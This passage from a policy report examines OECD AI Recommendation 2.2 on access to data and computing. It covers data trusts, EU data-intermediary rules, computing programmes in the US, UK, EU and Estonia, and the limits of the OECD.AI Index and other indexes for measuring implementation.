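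The hardest objection is that people cannot take their data back out of a trained model. A developer can retrain the model without the withdrawn records, but this is expensive for a large model and doesn't change copies that others have already downloaded. A trust can reduce the problem through contracts that require the developer to leave withdrawn records out of the next version or forbid it to publish the model. The trust should also tell people before they join that withdrawal applies only to future use. The right to leave is a much weaker safeguard for AI training than for ordinary research, so the trustees' initial decision to grant access matters more.

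### OECD and EU rules, and national data libraries

In October 2021, the OECD adopted a broader text on the subject, the *Recommendation of the Council on Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data*, which is also non-binding. It covers personal and non-personal data in the public and private sectors, and asks governments to build trust, encourage investment in data and promote responsible sharing. It is more useful than Recommendation 2.2 to an official designing a data-sharing scheme, because it treats open data and restricted access as options to choose between based on the risks.

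The EU has gone further by regulating data intermediaries, which arrange sharing between those who hold data and those who want it. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 includes fiduciary language about acting in people's best interests. This resembles the ODI's position in that it involves a duty of loyalty but doesn't require a legal trust.

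Under the Act, intermediaries must notify the authorities, a compulsory system that some companies have found too rigid. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Only registered services could then use an official EU label, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*. The main objection comes from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, which warns in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the label could become nominal once registration is less closely tied to enforceable safeguards. Much depends on how many services register, because the public may not notice that a steward lacks the label.

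The change is not yet law. A draft report from two European Parliament committees in June 2026 included new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states agreed their own position on 21 October. The compulsory system stays in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect.

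The same package could also weaken data trusts, because the member states want to open up personal data for AI training, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). A developer who can lawfully train on personal data without asking permission has less reason to negotiate with a trust.

In a national data library, the state is the steward of the data. The UK's governing Labour Party promised a National Data Library in its 2024 election manifesto, to bring together public-sector research data. A library can start with data the government already holds and needs no new legal form. But the government would both hold the data and decide who may use it, and patients in England have already reacted badly to a similar arrangement.

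### Sharing models, code and language data

In the Recommendation, "AI knowledge" also includes code and models, which developers often share by publishing them. The OECD values open-source tools and good training datasets because they spread the technology and let many people help fix bugs. Publishing is also far cheaper than running a trust.

Open datasets are harder to sustain than open code. *Enabling an Open-Source AI Ecosystem as a Building Block for Public AI* (Odrozek, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of 30 people who build open datasets. Unclear copyright law deters volunteers who cannot afford lawyers, more and more websites block AI crawlers, and short grants rarely pay for maintenance. The brief recommends that G7 governments digitise public-domain works and give dataset builders a chance to correct licensing mistakes before facing liability. Both measures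 would fit Recommendation 2.2 and cost little compared with a supercomputer.

Governments have a particular reason to support data in national languages because developers have little commercial incentive to serve languages with few speakers. India, which is not an adherent, built an AI translation system called Bhashini for its many languages. But openness does not suit every community. Odrozek and colleagues warn that outsiders may exploit Indigenous cultural data, and Hardinges mentions a suggestion that data trusts could help Māori people keep control of theirs.

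The OECD says that ways of sharing AI knowledge "must respect privacy, intellectual property and other rights", but it does not explain what should take priority when sharing conflicts with those rights. For code, the author's licence usually determines what can be shared. But a dataset of web text may have millions of copyright holders, and a published model can sometimes reproduce private details from its training data. The developers of StarCoder, an open model for writing code, let programmers check whether their work was in the training data and remove it. Ding and colleagues object that such tools leave all the effort to individuals.

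In a poll of 37 participants, about 80% favoured sharing the choir recordings for non-commercial uses that credited the choirs and kept the same licence. Under this collective approach, a licence on those terms would respect the singers' wishes, but it would prevent small companies from selling products built on the recordings.

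## What adherents have done and how progress is measured

The OECD's 2024 report to its Council is the fullest account of what adherents have done. Most of its evidence comes from the OECD's database of national AI policies. Twice a year the OECD invites officials known as national contact points, in 70 jurisdictions, to report new policies in a structured survey, with fields for each policy's budget and intended beneficiaries. In December 2023 it also asked delegates in its AI working party, in a questionnaire, about difficulties with the Recommendation and whether it was still relevant.

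### What governments had reported by early 2024

By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, of which 850 came from the EU and the 46 governments that had adhered by then. Adherents had reported 400 initiatives under Recommendation 2.2, compared with about 290 under 2.1 (research) and over 200 under 2.4 (skills). These figures add up to about 890, more than the 850 adherents reported in total, so some initiatives must count under more than one heading, and the 400 can't be read as separate programmes for the AI ecosystem. The sorting is loose in other ways. For example, the report names the National AI Research Resource only under 2.1.

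Half of the adherents, and the EU, had reported policies on AI computing and research infrastructure. Finland, Japan and Slovenia, for example, supported high-performance computing, while Canada and Israel tried to improve access for researchers and start-ups. Few had studied how much computing they had and how much they needed. The OECD gives Canada (2020) and the UK (2023) as examples of those that had. Fifty-nine percent of OECD countries had a public-sector data strategy, and at least eight adherents had initiatives to support language technology in their national languages.

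All of this depends on what officials chose to report. For the OECD's *Estonia's Digital Agenda 2030* (2025), a typical database entry, a national contact point supplied the information and an OECD analyst updated it a month later. Such an entry is good evidence of a policy's existence and goals, but it doesn't show whether any start-up got computing time. A government with no computing policy in the database may have none, or its officials may not have filled in the survey.

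The OECD concluded that the evidence "indicates progress" on Recommendation 2.2. It used the same wording for all ten principles, and for 2.2 it gave no earlier figure for comparison.

### Computing programmes in the US, the UK, the EU and Estonia

Governments have announced a great deal more computing since then. The main programmes differ in who owns the machines and who may use them.

| Programme | Main users | How the government provides computing | Scale |
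| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Researchers and teachers based in the US | Time on federal machines, plus company contributions | Proposed budget of $2.6 billion, which the pilot did not have when it began |
| UK AI Research Resource | Academic researchers and smaller firms | Public supercomputers | 5,448 Nvidia chips in the largest of the original machines |
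| EU gigafactories | Companies, researchers and public bodies | Purchases from private consortia | Up to seven sites, none yet running |
| Estonia | Public bodies, researchers and firms, depending on the scheme | A university cluster, a share in LUMI and planned purchases | €3.2 million of chips, then up to €20 million of services |

The US National Science Foundation opened its National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024. Applicants propose a project, and successful applicants get free computing time, cloud credits, datasets or models. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contributed some of these resources, which let the pilot start quickly but made its size depend partly on donors. The UK built its own machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge, and in 2025 the government promised to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030.

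The EU's AI factories are support centres built around supercomputers that the EU and its member states fund through a joint body, EuroHPC. The centres offer computing time and technical help to researchers, start-ups and small firms. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places one of these supercomputers, JUPITER, among the world's ten most powerful, and a second machine of the same class should arrive in 2027.

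The EU's AI gigafactories are still at the tender stage. Bidding opened on 30 July 2026 with a headline figure of €30 billion, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was firm. *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* (Telecompaper) reported that the EU aims to raise over €10 billion in public money, including member states' contributions, and expects this to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The European Commission thinks each site needs at least €4–5 billion, so seven would cost at least €28–35 billion, which is nearly all of the €30 billion or more.

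Eighteen member states and the Commission are jointly buying computing services for companies, researchers and public bodies. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this kind of public money as "guaranteed demand", since private consortia will run the gigafactories on a mainly commercial basis. This could support Recommendation 2.2 if governments give the computing hours to users who couldn't otherwise afford them. If they use the hours mostly to make the sites profitable, the scheme will add capacity but do little to widen access. Nobody can tell yet, because bids were due only in November 2026. Contracts should follow in early 2027, and the first centres should be ready within 18 months of signing, which means the second half of 2028.

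Estonia, with 1.3 million people, has far fewer resources. No major cloud provider had a public cloud computing region there in 2024, according to Russo, Mollins and Rispal's OECD chapter on Estonian AI policy. The country gets large-scale computing as a member of the consortium behind LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and an Estonian cloud company handles access.

Russo and colleagues also overstate the case when they write that Estonia has no high-performance computing of its own. The University of Tartu has a cluster called Rocket, and in August 2025 the university and the justice and digital ministry announced a purchase of graphics processors worth about €3.2 million. In UT HPC's *Government boosts AI training capacity with a €3.2m procurement* (2025), the head of the university's computing centre expected capacity to grow tenfold, enough to cut a two-week training run to a couple of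 days. All public-sector institutions will be able to use the new chips, including for sensitive data they could not send abroad.

ERR News' *Estonia eyes €20 million share of EU's €10 billion AI computing drive* reports that Estonia also plans to buy up to €20 million of gigafactory services between 2028 and 2032 from a consortium that opens a branch in the country. That is up to 0.2% of the joint procurement, or about €4 million a year over five years, a little more than the one-off purchase for Tartu.

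Chip counts and budgets, which governments like to publish, are a poor measure of access. The number of applicants each programme rejects and how long accepted applicants wait would be much more informative. Judged by eligibility alone, the UK and EU schemes are more inclusive than the American pilot because they are more open to ordinary companies.

### More projects for computing than for data

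Recommendation 2.2 lists data first and has a separate sentence on data sharing, but governments' projects are more often for infrastructure. Of the 185 "sovereign AI" projects that CNAS counts worldwide, 59% are for infrastructure and 9% are for data.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. CNAS also covers governments that have not adhered, and it looks at national control over AI, where a data centre is a more obvious project than a data-sharing agreement. Many data policies are also laws or portals, which would not be called sovereign AI projects. Counting projects also gives a supercomputer the same weight as a small dataset. Still, a ratio of more than six to one is hard to explain by definitions alone.

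The evidence on open government data is better, at least for OECD members. The OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026) gives them an average score of 0.53 out of 1 for their open data policies in 2025, up from 0.48 in 2023. Governments did better at publishing data and making it accessible than at helping people use it. This is a weakness for AI developers, because a published table without documentation or support may be unusable as training data.

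Some governments also rely on AI knowledge that others have shared. CNAS finds that most countries with model projects adapt freely available models to local data, at a fraction of the cost of developing their own. A small country can do this with modest computing power if it has good data in its own language. To collect such data, Estonia ran a campaign in 2022 that asked citizens to donate recordings of their speech. It anonymized the recordings and published them for training speech recognition.

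### The OECD.AI Index

The 2024 report could count policies but not compare results. To address this, the OECD published a technical paper in February 2026 on the OECD.AI Index, a composite measure of how far countries have implemented the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). According to the OECD's *AI Index* project page, the OECD had wanted the index to inform the 2024 review, but it came almost two years too late.

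The index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments. Each component has sub-components made up of one or more indicators, with 28 indicators in all. Statisticians estimate missing values, convert the units to a common scale, and then weight and combine the results. In the published scores, each sub-component is scored from 0 to 1, and the index is the average of these scores.

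The OECD does not intend the index as a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation, and it warns that year-to-year changes may reflect new indicators or data. The index covers only OECD members for now, so adherents such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore have no score.

Two of the OECD's data sources are directly relevant to Recommendation 2.2. Lehdonvirta and colleagues designed their count of public cloud computing partly for use in the index, and the OECD's digital government survey includes an item on whether a government has a strategic approach to cloud infrastructure. Both are useful, but the cloud count leaves out price and quantity, and the survey item doesn't measure access to computing power, so start-ups can wait months for chips even where the government has an excellent cloud strategy.

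Averaging can also hide a serious shortage and progress in fixing it. Suppose the component for Recommendation 2.2 had three equally weighted parts: computing, data and connectivity. A country with 0.2 for computing and 0.8 for each of the others would score 0.6, the same as a country with 0.6 for everything, though only the first has a serious shortage. If the first country then raised its computing score to 0.8, the component would rise by 0.2. An overall index of five equally weighted components would rise by only 0.04, so a government that looked only at the index would hardly notice the improvement.

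Estonia's overall score for 2024, for example, is about the OECD average and above those of Latvia and Poland, according to Russo and colleagues. Its strengths in policy, research and bringing inventions to market offset its lack of domestic computing. NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, notes that the published results cover 2023 and 2024. They are therefore too early to reflect Tartu's new chips or the gigafactories.

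Other indexes rank the same countries differently. Estonia is among the top eight in the OECD's digital government index and the top five for open data, but only average in the OECD.AI Index. China came sixth of 195 countries in the 2025 readiness index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*), but second of 36 in the 2023 ranking from Stanford University's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). The two rankings cover different years and measure different things. Oxford Insights assesses how ready a government is to use AI, while Stanford measures activity such as research and investment. Stanford also lets users change the weights of its 42 indicators, which can change the order of countries.

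The indexes can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong, so a minister can usually find one that ranks the country well. A government that wants to climb a ranking may also choose to publish a new strategy document rather than make computing time cheaper. For Recommendation 2.2, the separate indicators are more useful than any total score. The Philippines, for instance, beat its regional average in the Oxford index but scored low on AI infrastructure, the part that matters to a start-up looking for GPUs.

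### Did the Recommendation cause these policies?

Governments often cite the Recommendation. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national AI strategies draw on it, Denmark and Ireland used it in guidelines for the public sector, and the UK based its principles for AI regulation on it. But none of these examples is a computing programme or a data-sharing scheme. A strategy may refer to the principles in general and still contain a chapter on supercomputers that they did not influence.

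The 400 initiatives under Recommendation 2.2 are evidence only that governments do things that match its text. Some were doing so before the text existed. The OECD's examples for 2.2 include an Estonian language technology programme that runs from 2018 to 2027 and the UK's data trusts, whose pilots also began before the Council adopted the Recommendation. British policy on data trusts probably influenced the OECD's wording, rather than the reverse.

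The questionnaire gives some support to the claim of influence. Most adherents reported positive outcomes from adhering, such as help in shaping national strategies and allocating resources. However, the respondents were delegates to the OECD's own working party and could not know what their governments would have done without the Recommendation. Participation may also have been low, since the report's charts on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI use answers from only 17 and seven respondents. Some adherents complained that the principles were too general to turn into practical measures.

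Governments also had strong reasons to build computing capacity apart from the Recommendation. The EU set up EuroHPC in 2018, and its Coordinated Plan on AI dates from December of that year. The plan covers much of the same ground as Recommendation 2.2, but it comes with EU funding programmes and a target, which the OECD gives as at least €20 billion a year in public and private investment by 2030. This gives EU members a much stronger incentive than the OECD text, which has no funding or legal force. The Government Office of Estonia, in a statement of the country's EU policy, argues that Estonia's digital economy needs affordable access to EU supercomputers. The United Arab Emirates has invested heavily without adhering to the Recommendation.

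A proper test of the Recommendation's effect would compare adherents with similar countries that did not adhere, before and after 2019. This is hard because nearly all wealthy democracies adhered, most of them at the same time, and the remaining countries differ in too many other ways.

The OECD's influence is much easier to see where it has offered something precise. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted its definition of an AI system. Recommendation 2.2 has no wording that legislators could copy in this way, but the OECD's 2023 blueprint for national compute plans offers a method that at least one government has used. According to Russo and colleagues, Estonia's justice and digital ministry assessed supply and demand for AI computing in line with the blueprint and based its plans for a local "AI gigafactory" on the results.

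This is the clearest link between the OECD's work on Recommendation 2.2 and a national decision about computing, though the account comes from the OECD. The link is also limited, because the gigafactory programme is an EU initiative and Estonia would probably have wanted a share anyway. The blueprint more plausibly affected how the ministry worked out what Estonia needed.
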